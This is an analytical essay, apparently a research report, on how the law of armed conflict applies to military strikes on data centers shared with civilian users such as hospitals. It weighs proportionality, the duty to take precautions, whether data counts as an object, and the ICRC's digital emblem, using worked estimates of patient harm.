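Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among patients already in neighboring hospitals. Pham and colleagues (2024), cited in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), looked instead at people who had a cardiac arrest outside a hospital. Among those taken to hospitals near one under attack, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 percent before the attack to 4.5 percent during it. Few patients have a cardiac arrest in any one month, so that figure is very uncertain. Still, the two findings are compatible, because a crowded emergency department is much more dangerous for someone who needs help within minutes than for a patient already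 in a bed upstairs.

Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries, along with posts from Reddit. They cataloged 316 kinds of harm to patients, more than half of them from the posts, which are harder to verify. Those most at risk were patients with emergencies such as strokes and patients whose regular treatment depends on digital systems, including people with cancer or diabetes. The researchers did not calculate an average effect because the outcomes measured in the studies were too different to combine.

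Their review also mentions a 2024 ransomware attack that disabled Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. The case resembles the loss of a data center because the attackers hit a supplier instead of a hospital. Reports linked the attack to one confirmed death and to 170 incidents of patient harm from canceled operations and transfusions.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that infected English hospitals admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day during the 2017 attack. The study detected no rise in deaths, but it looked only at deaths in emergency departments and so could have missed harm elsewhere.

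### Services that depend on AI models

Some services now need a working AI model as well as stored data. In 2024, 71 percent of American hospitals used predictive AI built into their records software, up from 66 percent in 2023, according to the US government's health technology office. A hospital can run some of these models on its own computers, but AI assistants that draft doctors' notes or reply to patients usually need a large language model in a remote data center.

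The strikes on Yandex also interrupted Alice, the company's AI assistant. Yandex announced on 11 October that it had restored access, but a reader later told Meduza that Alice was showing "clear signs of a personality breakdown". A partly restored assistant can do more harm than having no assistant if people trust its wrong answers.

A business can arrange a backup AI provider, but switching takes testing, and both providers may rent computers from the same cloud company. When ChatGPT failed for much of a day in June 2025, products that other companies had built on OpenAI's models also had errors.

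Staff can also take over when a system fails, but they may be out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found such a growth fell from 28.4 percent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop, and the AI was not a cloud service. If the effect is real, a hospital that loses its AI may do worse than it did before adopting it.

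### Why the harm is hard to forecast

Someone planning a strike would find it very difficult to predict these effects, because a data center's location doesn't show who depends on it, and even the users of a service often don't know which building it runs in. A hospital may buy its appointment software from one company, which rents a database from another, which runs it in a third company's data center. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centers in northern Virginia stopped customers of several British banks from using their apps.

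Internet access, hosting companies and court services all failed in Kyiv after a Russian attack, but outsiders could not tell which of them relied on the same damaged equipment, according to CircleID's *Russian Attack Disrupts Internet and Digital Services Across Kyiv*.

Small chances of dependence add up across many suppliers. Suppose a hospital uses 20 outside services, and each has a 5 percent chance of needing a particular data center. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one service needs it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An attacker who checked only the hospital's main supplier would probably miss the link.

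Failures also spread to services that never used the damaged building. When customers move to a competitor, its services may slow down under the extra load. Meduza attributes the scale of the Russian outages to the large share of companies that stored their data with Yandex. When so many companies depend on one provider, the others may not have enough capacity for every customer who needs to move.

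The ransomware results can provide a rough forecast, though it is probably too high for the loss of a single system. In a hospital with 200 patients, a rise in mortality of 1.27 percentage points would mean two or three extra deaths. Statistical uncertainty alone widens that range to between one and four. If a region has 30 such hospitals, and an attacker thinks each has a 10 percent chance of depending on the data center, the expected total is 30 × 0.1 × 2.54, or about eight extra deaths.

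That average could be badly misleading if all 30 hospitals use the same records company, because either all of them would depend on the building or none would. The attack would then have a 90 percent chance of causing no deaths in these hospitals and a 10 percent chance of causing about 76.

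## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Even a rough forecast of deaths matters legally, because an attacker may not strike a lawful target if it should expect civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. Georgetown Law's *Introduction to IHL Series* (2026) notes that news reports often use "disproportionate" to describe an airstrike that was merely unjustified. In the law of armed conflict, the word refers to the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage that an attacker must make before each strike.

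### What goes on each side

The proportionality test weighs the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage against the "concrete and direct" military advantage. *The Dangerous Rise of "Dual-Use" Objects in War*, by Hathaway, Khan and Revkin, cites ICRC guidance that this advantage should be substantial and relatively immediate. An attacker should disregard a gain that would be barely perceptible or appear only in the long term.

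No treaty sets a number of civilian deaths that counts as excessive. During NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia, the commanding general could approve American strikes predicted to kill fewer than twenty civilians, and others needed approval from higher up. The figure determined who had to approve a strike, not whether it was lawful, because even a strike expected to kill two civilians could be excessive if it offered almost no military advantage.

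Courts and military lawyers usually ask what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. An attack expected to kill fifty civilians for a trivial gain is therefore unlawful even if the building turns out to be empty. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), sets a higher threshold for a war crime, requiring that the expected harm be "clearly" excessive.

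Mark Lattimer, who runs a civilian rights organization, reports in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) that Israel and some American officials have begun to ask instead whether the commander intended a violation. A careless commander could pass that test. Israel also argues that outsiders can't judge a strike without the attacker's intelligence. Lattimer replies that this defense works better for a single strike than for a pattern of strikes that do extensive civilian damage. A UN tribunal held, in the case of the general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, that apparently disproportionate attacks can support an inference that civilians were the real target.

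As in the test for a military objective, economic and political gains do not count as military advantage. An attacker who destroys a bank's data center can't weigh the bank's lost revenue against the harm to civilians. In 2005, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission upheld an attack on a power station partly because of the station's economic importance to Eritrea, and it treated effective pressure to end a war as an obvious military advantage. Schmitt objects that this reasoning removes the word "military" from the test.

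An attacker can try to evade the limit by choosing a target with some military use and treating the pressure on civilians as a side effect. *Air Power, Coercion, and Dual-Use Infrastructure* (2008) warns that a broad definition of "military objective" makes this possible. But according to Lattimer, the ICC has held that an attack can count as directed against civilians even if it also targeted a military objective. A data center's military use would therefore not excuse a strike if the evidence showed that the attacker was also targeting its civilian users.

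### The whole building or its parts

When a building has both military and civilian users, states disagree about whether damage to its civilian parts counts as harm.

Under the US Law of War Manual, a military objective is not a civilian object, so damage to it is not weighed against the military advantage of an attack. Israel takes the same position, as does Denmark for objects that can't in practice be divided. Schmitt reports in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (2021) that many armed forces take this approach or a similar one. Harm to civilians inside a targeted building still counts, as does damage to neighboring buildings. Hathaway and colleagues give the example of an apartment building with thirty apartments, one of which is used to store weapons. Under this approach, an attacker would have to weigh the residents' lives but not the loss of the other 29 homes.

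Some of these states are more cautious in practice. Israel counts damage to civilian belongings inside a building, such as furniture, and its military lawyers told Schmitt that the military tries to spare the parts the enemy isn't using. Denmark tells its forces to count the civilian share when it is of "particular and direct importance" to protected people, which would probably cover a data center that hospitals depend on. Both governments regard most of this restraint as policy rather than law, so they believe they could legally drop it.

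The ICRC also classifies the whole building as a military objective, but it says an attacker must count damage to the civilian parts and the effect on civilian use. Otherwise, it argues, a minor military use could mean that harm to the rest of the building does not count at all. Hathaway and colleagues want states to adopt this position explicitly. In *Speed, Scale and Disregard*, McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard (2026) list overly broad use of the label "military objective" among the causes of civilian harm in current wars.

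The wording of the rule favors the American view. The rule counts damage to "civilian objects", which the protocol defines as everything that is not a military objective. If the whole building is a military objective, it is hard to see how part of it can be a civilian object. Schmitt criticizes the ICRC's approach on this ground and adds that it could encourage armies to hide in large civilian buildings. But he accepts that the American approach can permit attacks whose real effect on civilians far outweighs the military need.

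Schmitt therefore proposes treating parts of a building as separate objects if the attacker can identify the part in military use and strike it alone. If an army's servers had their own hall, the other halls might remain civilian objects, but if its software moved among all the halls, the building would be a single target. Under this approach, a force with precise weapons would have to spare civilian halls that a less capable enemy could lawfully destroy. In 2021 he knew of no state that had adopted it.

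The dispute remains open. In July 2026 Schmitt called the whole-building approach the majority position, but the Just Security analysis of the Gulf strikes, which he co-wrote, describes the ICRC's view as widely accepted.

### One data center under both views

Suppose a commercial data center has 1,000 racks. An army's targeting software runs on 100 of them and has a live copy at another site. The other 900 racks serve civilian customers, including a network of ten hospitals with 200 patients each. Twelve people are on shift, and the attacker expects a strike to destroy the building and kill three of them.

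A lawyer who spoke to Meduza about the strikes on Wildberries argued that a warehouse can't be attacked if weapons are only a negligible share of its goods. If a tenth of a data center's racks run targeting software, that share is hardly negligible, so we assume here that the building is a lawful target.

| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Three staff killed | Counts | Counts |
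| Patients who die because records are missing, if foreseeable | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to neighboring buildings | Counts | Counts |
| 900 civilian racks destroyed | Does not count | Counts |
| Shoppers inconvenienced by a website outage | Does not count | Does not count |

If mortality rose as much as the ransomware research found, which is probably an overestimate here, about 25 more of the 2,000 patients would die. Including the staff, the strike would kill about 28 people. The army's software would be running again within minutes. Under either view, a reasonable commander would probably have to call off the strike.

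The two views can lead to different conclusions when few lives are at risk. Suppose the staff have left and the hospitals have moved to another provider. If each civilian rack and its contents are worth $200,000, the strike would still destroy $180 million of civilian equipment. Under the ICRC's view, that loss is hard to justify for a few minutes' interruption. Under the American view, there may be no civilian harm to weigh, so proportionality would not prevent the strike. The attacker would still have to show a definite military advantage.

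Server ownership could complicate the American and Israeli view. Just Security treats servers as part of the building because they are probably fixed to it and networked. But in a colocation center, a clinic may own the servers in its rented rack, and it could argue that they are more like furniture, which Israel does count when weighing civilian harm.

### How backups lower both the gain and the harm

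The effects of a strike can vary greatly depending on who has a working backup elsewhere. In the table below, the army's software is down for two days without a backup and ten minutes with one. The attacker thinks the hospitals' backup has a 90 percent chance of working, which lowers expected patient deaths from 25 to 2.5.

| Who has a backup | Army's software is down for | Expected civilian deaths |
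|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 days | 28 |
| Only the army | 10 minutes | 28 |
| Only the hospitals | 2 days | 5 to 6 |
| Both | 10 minutes | 5 to 6 |

The strike is hardest to justify when only the army has a backup, and easiest when only the hospitals do. The lower death figures are averages that account for a 10 percent chance that the hospitals' backup fails and about 25 patients die.

Just Security holds that the army's backup reduces the military advantage without eliminating it. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, two West Point lawyers, go further in their Lieber Institute essay on dual-purpose objects. They argue that copies elsewhere may leave too little advantage for a server to be a military objective at all. UNIDIR says instead that an attacker must assess the advantage independently of any backup. It gives no reason, and this is hard to reconcile with a test that depends on "the circumstances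 ruling at the time", which include a working backup. Ignoring the backup would also make it easier to justify killing people for little military advantage.

An attacker that counts the combined advantage of destroying both of the army's sites must also count the people harmed at both.

Each strike can also make the next one more harmful. If a hospital keeps copies of its records in two availability zones, losing the first copy may cause little trouble, but losing the second could leave it with no records. An attacker would therefore have to recalculate the expected harm before a second strike.

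### The bombing of Serbian state television

NATO's attack on Serbian state television also gained little by hitting one part of a resilient network. On 23 April 1999, NATO bombed the broadcaster's building in central Belgrade at night, while staff were working there. The bombing killed 16 people, and broadcasting resumed within hours.

NATO said it struck the broadcaster because the station's equipment was part of the Yugoslav military communications network and because the station spread government propaganda. A committee set up by the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed the bombing campaign and reported in 2000. It considered the strike legally acceptable if NATO aimed to disrupt military communications, but doubted that stopping propaganda alone would justify it.

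The committee acknowledged that the short interruption raised questions about the military advantage. But NATO had attacked other parts of the communications network the same night, and the committee thought the advantage should not be judged by one strike alone. It described the number of deaths as high but not clearly disproportionate, and recommended against opening an investigation.

Amnesty International disagreed and called the attack a war crime. Relatives of the dead took 17 European NATO members to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2001 that it lacked jurisdiction. As a result, no court has decided whether the strike was lawful.

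The committee's report is a weak precedent for attacks on data centers. It advised a prosecutor and did not bind any court, and it noted that NATO had answered questions about specific incidents only in general terms. An attacker could still cite it to argue that a brief outage at one data center contributed to the defeat of a larger network. That argument would require an actual plan to defeat a military network, not just disruption of a cloud company's civilian services.

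### Which indirect effects count

Most of the expected deaths in the hospital example would occur far from the explosion. According to Schmitt's 2021 essay, the prevailing view is that an attacker must count indirect deaths, injuries and damage if they are foreseeable and not too remote.

States differ on which indirect harms are too remote to count. The US manual counts the loss of power at a hospital connected to a bombed power station, but not the jobs lost when a tank factory is destroyed or the financial harm to a dead soldier's family. A hospital's loss of patient records after a strike on a data center closely resembles the loss of power, while the closure of a shop whose website was offline for a month is closer to the loss of factory jobs.

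NATO's 2021 handbook on protecting civilians tells planners to consider second- and third-order effects, including disruption to telecommunications and financial services. By May 2025, 88 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. They promised to take account of indirect effects they could reasonably foresee, though the declaration is not legally binding.

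Financial disruption may count as civilian harm if it leads to physical harm. According to Just Security, trouble accessing a bank account does not count unless it eventually causes something like severe hunger. The Yandex Pay customer who had no money for food might therefore matter more when weighing harm against military advantage than a company that lost millions in sales.

Critics argue that commanders can't be expected to predict these effects. A commander who considers bombing a power station may not know whether a nearby hospital has a generator, how much fuel it has or how many patients are in urgent need. With a data center, the commander may not even know which hospitals depend on it.

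Hathaway and colleagues reply that armed forces plan many strikes carefully over time, and that evidence from past wars and better modeling tools make indirect harm easier to predict. The point about planning applies well to data centers because they don't move and long-range drones may take hours to reach them. Evidence about data centers is also growing, and after the reports from Russia in October 2026, an attacker could hardly claim that failures of payment apps or glucose monitors were unimaginable.

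Opinio Juris concludes that strikes on shared data centers are difficult to justify as proportionate, because a bomb can't hit only the military servers and many civilian services depend on the others. That seems right for a large cloud site that serves hospitals, but it is less convincing for a small site where civilian services have good backups and an important military system runs nowhere else.

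Judges can disagree about whether an attack was justified. In 1993 Bosnian Croat forces destroyed the Old Bridge in Mostar, which their enemies used for military purposes. This cut off Muslim residents on one side of the river from food and medicine. In 2013 trial judges at the UN war crimes tribunal ruled that the bridge was a military objective but that destroying it was disproportionate. The appeals judges reversed the finding in 2017, ruling that military necessity justified the attack.

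### The 1991 attacks on Iraq's power grid

The best-known example of large indirect harm comes from the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition bombed power stations and other parts of Iraq's electricity system, and generation fell to a few percent of its prewar level. Water pumps and sewage plants stopped, and waterborne diseases spread.

The Pentagon defended the attacks by arguing that many civilian objects also served the armed forces. Critics objected that armed forces usually have their own generators. If so, Iraq was close to the worst case in the table above, because the army had backup power and many civilians did not.

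Ascherio and colleagues surveyed Iraqi households after the war and estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1992 that about 46,900 more children under five died from January to August 1991 than expected. They attributed the increase to the war and trade sanctions together, and uprisings also took place that spring, so the survey does not show how many children died because the power failed.

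No court ruled on the attacks. The United States continued to bomb electricity systems in later wars, although in Yugoslavia it also used weapons designed to interrupt power without destroying equipment.

The ICC has since issued arrest warrants for a Russian defense minister and three senior military officials over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system. According to Lattimer, the allegations include attacking civilian objects and causing excessive civilian harm. The warrants do not establish guilt, but a trial could clarify how judges weigh the loss of a service that both civilians and soldiers use.

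Power cuts are usually more dangerous than data center outages, because hospitals, water plants and the data centers themselves need electricity. The Iraqi death toll is therefore a poor guide to the harm a strike on one cloud site would cause, but it is evidence that harm can continue long after the bombing and that counting only the people killed by explosions may miss most of it.

### When undamaged equipment stops working

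A strike on a data center can disable equipment that it doesn't touch. During the cyberattack that affected Yale New Haven Health, for example, the radiotherapy machines were undamaged, but staff couldn't use them without the treatment plans stored in the cloud. Lawyers disagree about whether such a loss of function counts as "damage".

Harm to patients whose treatment suffers counts either way, because injury is on the list of harms. The dispute matters when equipment stops working but nobody is hurt, as when a university laboratory can't run its instruments for a month.

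Most statements on this point come from debates about when a cyber operation counts as an attack. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 reports that most of its experts treated a loss of function as damage, though some of them did so only if the equipment needed repair or replacement. Khachatryan's Lieber Institute essay on Wildberries says that a payment disruption that ends within days and leaves the systems intact does not meet this threshold under any interpretation.

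France said in 2019 that a cyber operation is an attack if it stops equipment from providing its intended service, even temporarily. Israel took a narrower position in 2020, saying that a cyber operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage. Schmitt argued in 2021 that losing the use of a building is not damage, although the building's use can affect how heavily its destruction is weighed. Hathaway and colleagues want attackers to count civilians' loss of use as well.

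According to Just Security, it is unsettled whether a loss of function ever counts in a proportionality assessment. All sides agree that mere inconvenience does not. If a university lost the use of its instruments for a month, France could give that harm some weight while Israel gave it none.

### Whether data is an object

A storage drive is clearly an object, but lawyers disagree about whether the data on it is one too. If it is, permanently losing a town's land records counts as civilian damage in itself. If it isn't, the attacker may have to count only the damage to the drive, which might cost a few hundred dollars.

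The treaties don't settle what counts as an "object". According to the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024), the Rome Statute does not define the term, and Additional Protocol I defines civilian objects only as objects that are not military objectives.

| Position | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| At least some data is an object | France, Germany, Costa Rica |
| Data is generally not an object | Israel, Denmark, most Tallinn Manual experts |

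The Tallinn Manual relies on the ordinary meaning of "object" and on a 1987 ICRC commentary that describes an object as visible and tangible. The ICRC now argues that essential civilian data should not lose protection merely because digital files have replaced paper ones. This is a strong argument about what the law should protect, but few states have adopted it as a description of current law.

Whether data counts as an object under the law of armed conflict may depend on the kind of data. *Scenario 12*, from CCDCOE, a cyber defense center in Tallinn, considers military data, essential civilian datasets and enemy propaganda separately. Treating data as an object could also expose some of it to attack. UNIDIR asks whether military data could then be a lawful target in its own right. If so, an attacker could reach it by destroying the hardware that holds it.

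Schmitt's point about use could narrow the disagreement when the target is a building. If an object's use affects how much its damage counts, a drive holding a town's only land records should count for more than an empty one, even if the records are not objects. If a copy existed elsewhere, most of that difference would disappear. Under the American view of shared buildings, though, an attacker might still leave the drive and its contents out of the civilian harm, as parts of a military objective.

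### Hospitals, food and water

Additional Protocol I gives medical units special protection, requiring parties to respect and protect them at all times. A civilian hospital loses this protection only if it is used for acts harmful to the enemy outside its humanitarian role. Even then, the protection ends only after the enemy has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate.

A hospital's own server room shares the hospital's protection. The Tallinn Manual extends the rule to computers, networks and data integral to a medical unit's work, which could include patient records in a rented rack. But the protocol defines medical units as units used exclusively for medical purposes, so a few hospital racks probably don't make an entire commercial data center immune. An attacker must not target the hospital's servers, and if it targets an army's servers in the same building, it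 must count the effect on patients when assessing proportionality.

Article 54 separately protects objects indispensable to civilian survival, such as food, crops and drinking water installations. An attacker may not destroy them or make them useless in order to deny civilians what they provide. The exceptions are supplies used only by enemy forces and objects that directly support military action. Even under the second exception, an attack is unlawful if it may be expected to leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move.

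The ICRC regards these rules as generally customary, and Schmitt agrees. The United States accepts the ban on starving civilians but does not accept that every part of Article 54 is customary law. This difference could matter in the Gulf, because neither the United States nor Iran has ratified the protocol.

Opinio Juris suggests that Article 54 might cover data centers, since software now helps manage water and other essentials. Kuwait, for example, gets about 90 percent of its drinking water from desalination plants. Destroying a data center in order to shut down those plants could count as making them "useless" under the article. The ban would be harder to apply if the attacker's purpose was instead to disable targeting software hosted in the same building.

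The attacker would still have to count the expected effect on the water supply. Suppose a city has three days of stored water. If its engineers can get the desalination plant running manually within a day, a strike on the software may cause little harm. If they need ten days, the city will be without water for a week, and the attacker should expect people to die or flee.

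## What attackers, defenders and companies must do to spare civilians

A strike is unlawful if the attacker could feasibly have avoided some of the expected civilian harm, even when that harm is not excessive. If waiting for the night shift would cut the expected deaths from five to one without reducing the military advantage, the attacker has to wait. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the attacker's precautions, and Article 58 lists the defender's. Customary law imposes most of the same duties on states outside the protocol, such as Iran, Israel and the United States.

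### Verifying the target

An attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. If the target is a shared data center, the attacker also needs to learn who else depends on the building, because otherwise it can't judge which precautions would help.

A cloud provider may not know what a military customer is doing. The Intercept reported that Google executives worried they would be unable to tell how the Israeli military was using their cloud. An enemy knows even less, so checking how a shared data center is being used may take weeks of intelligence work.

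Armed forces may not allow that much time. Buzatu questions whether people could properly review the 1,000 targets that US forces reportedly found in Iran in a day. She calculates that human review of even 500 targets, at 15 to 30 minutes each, would take 125 to 250 hours, or full shifts for 16 to 32 people. Public reports don't describe a review on that scale, though this doesn't prove there was none. Half an hour is very little time to find out which hospitals keep their records in a data center. But a data center stays in one place, so an attacker can't easily argue that it had no time to look further, unless it expected the military work to move elsewhere.

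### Choosing weapons and timing

The attacker must choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it. According to a Just Security analysis, an attacker that could hit only the part of a data center with the military servers would have to do so, but physical attacks probably can't usually be that selective, especially because of the risk of fire.

The dispute over shared buildings also affects this duty. Under the American and Israeli view, an attacker must choose a narrower attack to spare neighboring buildings and the people inside the targeted building, but not to spare civilian servers there. Under the ICRC's view, the attacker must also try to spare any servers it can identify as purely civilian.

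Few people work in a data center at any hour, so striking at night may save only a few staff. Waiting a week for a hospital group to move its records could save more lives. But if the enemy is using software in the data center to direct attacks every night, people on the attacker's side could die during that week, and the law does not require a delay that isn't feasible.

### Interrupting a service instead of destroying it

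Just Security suggests that a cyber operation might disable the military's access to a data center or affect only particular servers. If an attacker needed the enemy's targeting software offline during a two-day offensive, locking the army out for those two days would give the same advantage as burning down the building, and hospitals would keep the records they store there. The attacker would have to choose the cyber operation if it were feasible.

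A cyber operation often won't be feasible. Breaking into a large cloud company's network usually takes long preparation, and a failed attempt can alert the defender. The attacker may not know how long the interruption will last or whether the army has switched to a copy elsewhere. Some armed forces have no hackers capable of the operation.

Digital operations can also spread beyond their target. On 24 February 2022, as Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled modems on a commercial satellite network that the Ukrainian armed forces used. The attack also cut off tens of thousands of civilian users across Europe and disabled remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. Restoring service took time because the network's owner, Viasat, had to send out about 30,000 replacement modems.

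States disagree about which rules apply to cyber operations. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026) examines the consequences of states' different interpretations of "attack" and "data". A state that doesn't regard loss of function alone as an attack may conclude that the detailed duties to verify targets and warn civilians don't apply to a cyber operation that only interrupts a service.

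A government that doesn't consider data an object would still have to take "constant care" to spare civilians, a general duty under Article 57. This duty covers every military operation and requires more care as the risk to civilians rises, according to CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*. The Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of Care* argues that constant care is the most promising rule for protecting people's data in war. It could, for example, require the government's hackers to leave patient records intact. But the duty is broad, so it gives a commander less guidance than a specific rule would.

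### Preferring the less harmful target

When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar advantage, it must choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least.

Suppose targeting software runs in a shared data center and sends its results to a field headquarters. If disabling the headquarters would stop the same operations, the attacker should strike it instead of the data center. If other headquarters could take over within an hour, striking the headquarters would no longer offer a similar advantage, and the rule would not apply. The United States has said it does not regard this rule as customary law, although its forces must still take feasible precautions.

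### Warning people who are far away

An attacker must give effective advance warning of an attack that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Staff warned of an attack on a data center can protect themselves by leaving, as people can at most targets, but the patients and bank customers who depend on it are safer only if someone moves their data in time.

Moving the data can take days. A hospital with 50 terabytes of records and scans would need about 11 hours to copy them over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. If a hundred such customers shared a 100-gigabit-per-second link, copying everything would take more than four and a half days. An army with a live copy at another site, however, could move its software in minutes.

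An attacker would often argue that a warning long enough to help civilians would also give the defender time to move its military work elsewhere. That argument is reasonable if the software has no copy at another site and the defender could make one before the strike. It is weaker if the defender already has a live copy, because a warning would then help the defender save little more.

On 11 March 2026, ten days after the first strikes on Amazon, Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of about 30 sites linked to American technology companies. SMEX describes this as a warning that the sites were legitimate targets. Some customers may have used the time to move their data, but people could not tell from such a long list which site was in danger, or when. The list resembles a general threat more than the effective warning the law requires, and it came too late for anyone affected by the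 first strikes.

### Canceling an attack

An attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that civilian harm would be excessive. Many long-range drones fly to coordinates set before launch, and their operators may be unable to call them back, so the last check that could stop the attack may come hours before impact.

An attacker that plans several strikes can stop between them. Customers had been reporting trouble with Yandex's payment service for three days when drones hit a third Yandex site on 11 October. Ukraine had to consider that problem before the third strike, even if it had not foreseen it before the first.

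### What defenders must do

Article 58 requires defenders, "to the maximum extent feasible", to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, to try to move civilians and civilian objects under their control away from military objectives, and to take other necessary precautions.

*Taking Care Against the Computer* (McKenzie and Massingham, 2021) applies these duties to digital infrastructure, starting with the most basic, keeping military installations away from civilians. Two of the Kyiv data centers that Russia hit were in office buildings. If either ran military software, as Russia claimed of the sites it attacked, the question would be whether Ukraine could feasibly have run it elsewhere.

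Moving civilians' data away from a military objective can be easier than moving civilians, because nobody has to leave home. A health ministry could copy hospital records to another site before the army begins using the data center that holds them. Other precautions include keeping and testing backups and telling hospitals which services might fail. Fire-resistant walls and reinforced halls can also help.

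Many of these steps are practicable only before a war. The central point of *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) is that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians once fighting begins. In the UAE, drones hit Amazon's data centers the day after Iran began bombarding the country on 28 February, which was too soon for anyone to have moved a data center or built a separate military one.

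In its commentary on Article 58, the ICRC expects governments to prepare in peacetime. A state at peace could argue that the article does not yet apply to it, because the article addresses parties to a conflict. The objection matters for countries that host another state's military computing, since they may not plan to enter a war themselves. UNIDIR leaves open who should take each precaution (the host, the state whose forces benefit or the cloud company) and whether feasible precautions include strict physical separation.

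In their March analysis for Just Security, Klonowska and Schmitt suggest that a state should, where feasible, keep military work out of data centers that serve civilians. A state that needs a private provider can store classified data in a physically separate facility. If it can't separate the work, it can at least avoid buildings that hold critical civilian data, such as health or banking records.

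Under Article 51(8) of the protocol, an attacker must still meet its own duties when a defender fails to take precautions. If an army puts targeting software beside hospital records, an enemy must still verify the target, look for less harmful options and take into account the patients who may die. But the software may make the building a lawful target, so the patients are in more danger even if the enemy obeys every rule.

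If the army put its software there to deter an attack, it may have committed another violation. The protocol prohibits using civilians to shield military objectives, though lawyers could dispute whether that rule covers patients many kilometers from the building.

### Separating military and civilian work

A state can separate military work from civilian services to different degrees.

| Arrangement | Civilian harm likely from a strike | Main drawback |
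|---|---|---|
| Same machines, separated by software | Loss of services in the whole building | Military and civilian work can't be hit separately |
| Separate hall in a shared building | Loss of other halls through fire, smoke or power failure | Shared power and cooling |
| Separate building | Harm to staff and neighbors | High cost, and an enemy may identify it |
| Portable units on a military base | Harm to civilians on or near the base | Limited capacity |

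*In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) advises companies to consider labeling military workloads or routing them through separate infrastructure. A provider could use the labels to keep military workloads out of particular buildings. Labels alone don't protect anyone, because the machines are still shared and the enemy can't see the labels.

The same article warns that many companies may currently be unable to separate military from civilian work. When a government buys an ordinary commercial product, the provider may be able to tell the two uses apart only at the level of the individual user. Project Nimbus, under which Amazon and Google provide cloud services to Israel, covers civilian agencies, the defense ministry and state-owned arms companies, according to The Intercept.

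South Korea built a separate data center for its military, the Defense Integrated Data Center. According to Just Security, this separation kept a North Korean attack on the center from affecting civilian data and services. But a South Korean lawmaker said in 2017 that hackers had taken 235 gigabytes of military documents, including war plans. Israel, by contrast, argues that commercial clouds offer computing and storage that its own data centers can't match. Buzatu writes that armed forces in general buy commercial services because governments can't build equally advanced ones as quickly.

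A dedicated system is expensive partly because it needs its own spare capacity. If an army needs 30 megawatts of AI computing even after losing one site, it could build three 15-megawatt sites. At the prices Jensen Huang gave investors, the 45 megawatts would cost about $2.3 billion to $2.7 billion, and a third of the capacity would normally be spare. A cloud company can share its spare capacity among many customers, so the army would pay for less of it.

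The army would also have fewer places to move its work if an enemy hit a second site. In a cloud with twenty data centers, it might move that work to any of the others. This helps the army but endangers civilians, because it gives the enemy a reason to suspect all twenty buildings.

Separating military data centers from civilian ones helps civilians most if an enemy can tell which are military, but armies want to conceal this. Amazon offers cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon and does not publish their locations, according to The Intercept. The law does not require an army to mark its data centers, but if it hides them too well, the enemy may look for them among civilian ones.

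A government can reduce the danger to civilians by building military sites away from cities. The Intercept compares this to the placement of American nuclear missile silos in thinly populated parts of the Upper Midwest, where they would have drawn Soviet missiles away from larger populations. People who lived near the silos bore more of the risk, as would people living near a military data center.

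### The ICRC's digital emblem

Hospitals paint a red cross or red crescent on their roofs so that pilots can recognize them. Since 2020 the ICRC has been working with research institutions on a digital equivalent, according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. The ICRC's preferred design, the Authentic Digital Emblem, uses cryptographic signatures.

A hospital might publish a statement that the domain name of its records system belongs to a protected medical service, and sign it with a secret key. A competent authority, such as a health ministry, would confirm that the hospital may use the emblem. Someone planning a cyber operation could then look up the statement and check the signature, which is practically impossible to forge without the key.

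*Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, sets out requirements for digital emblem systems. In some uses, including protective emblems, the owner of a marked asset must not be able to detect that someone is checking for the emblem. Otherwise the check could warn the owner of an attack, and attackers would avoid looking for the emblem.

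The digital emblem would do little to protect a shared data center from a drone. The IETF group's current rules tie each emblem to an internet name, and a cloud company can move the service behind that name from one building to another. An enemy might learn that a provider hosts a hospital's systems, but probably not which building they are in. According to D'Cunha and Vignati, two ICRC advisers, the emblem also covers only the ICRC, the international Red Cross federation, certain activities of national societies, and digital systems used exclusively for medical purposes, which excludes a shared data center as a whole.

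D'Cunha and Vignati stress that the emblem is a sign of legal protection, not a security tool. It would be most useful in digital operations, where it could show hackers trying to interrupt an army's software which medical systems to avoid. Those systems are protected even if a government doesn't count a loss of function as an attack or data as an object.

Some organizations may worry that marking their systems with an emblem would make them easier to find. In Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace*, Laurent Gisel of the ICRC answers that people might have had the same fear about battlefield ambulances in 1864, but that the red cross made them safer. The precedent is encouraging, though it depended on armies being willing to respect the sign. An army could also misuse the emblem to hide military systems, which is one reason the ICRC wants states to write it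 into law and punish abuse.

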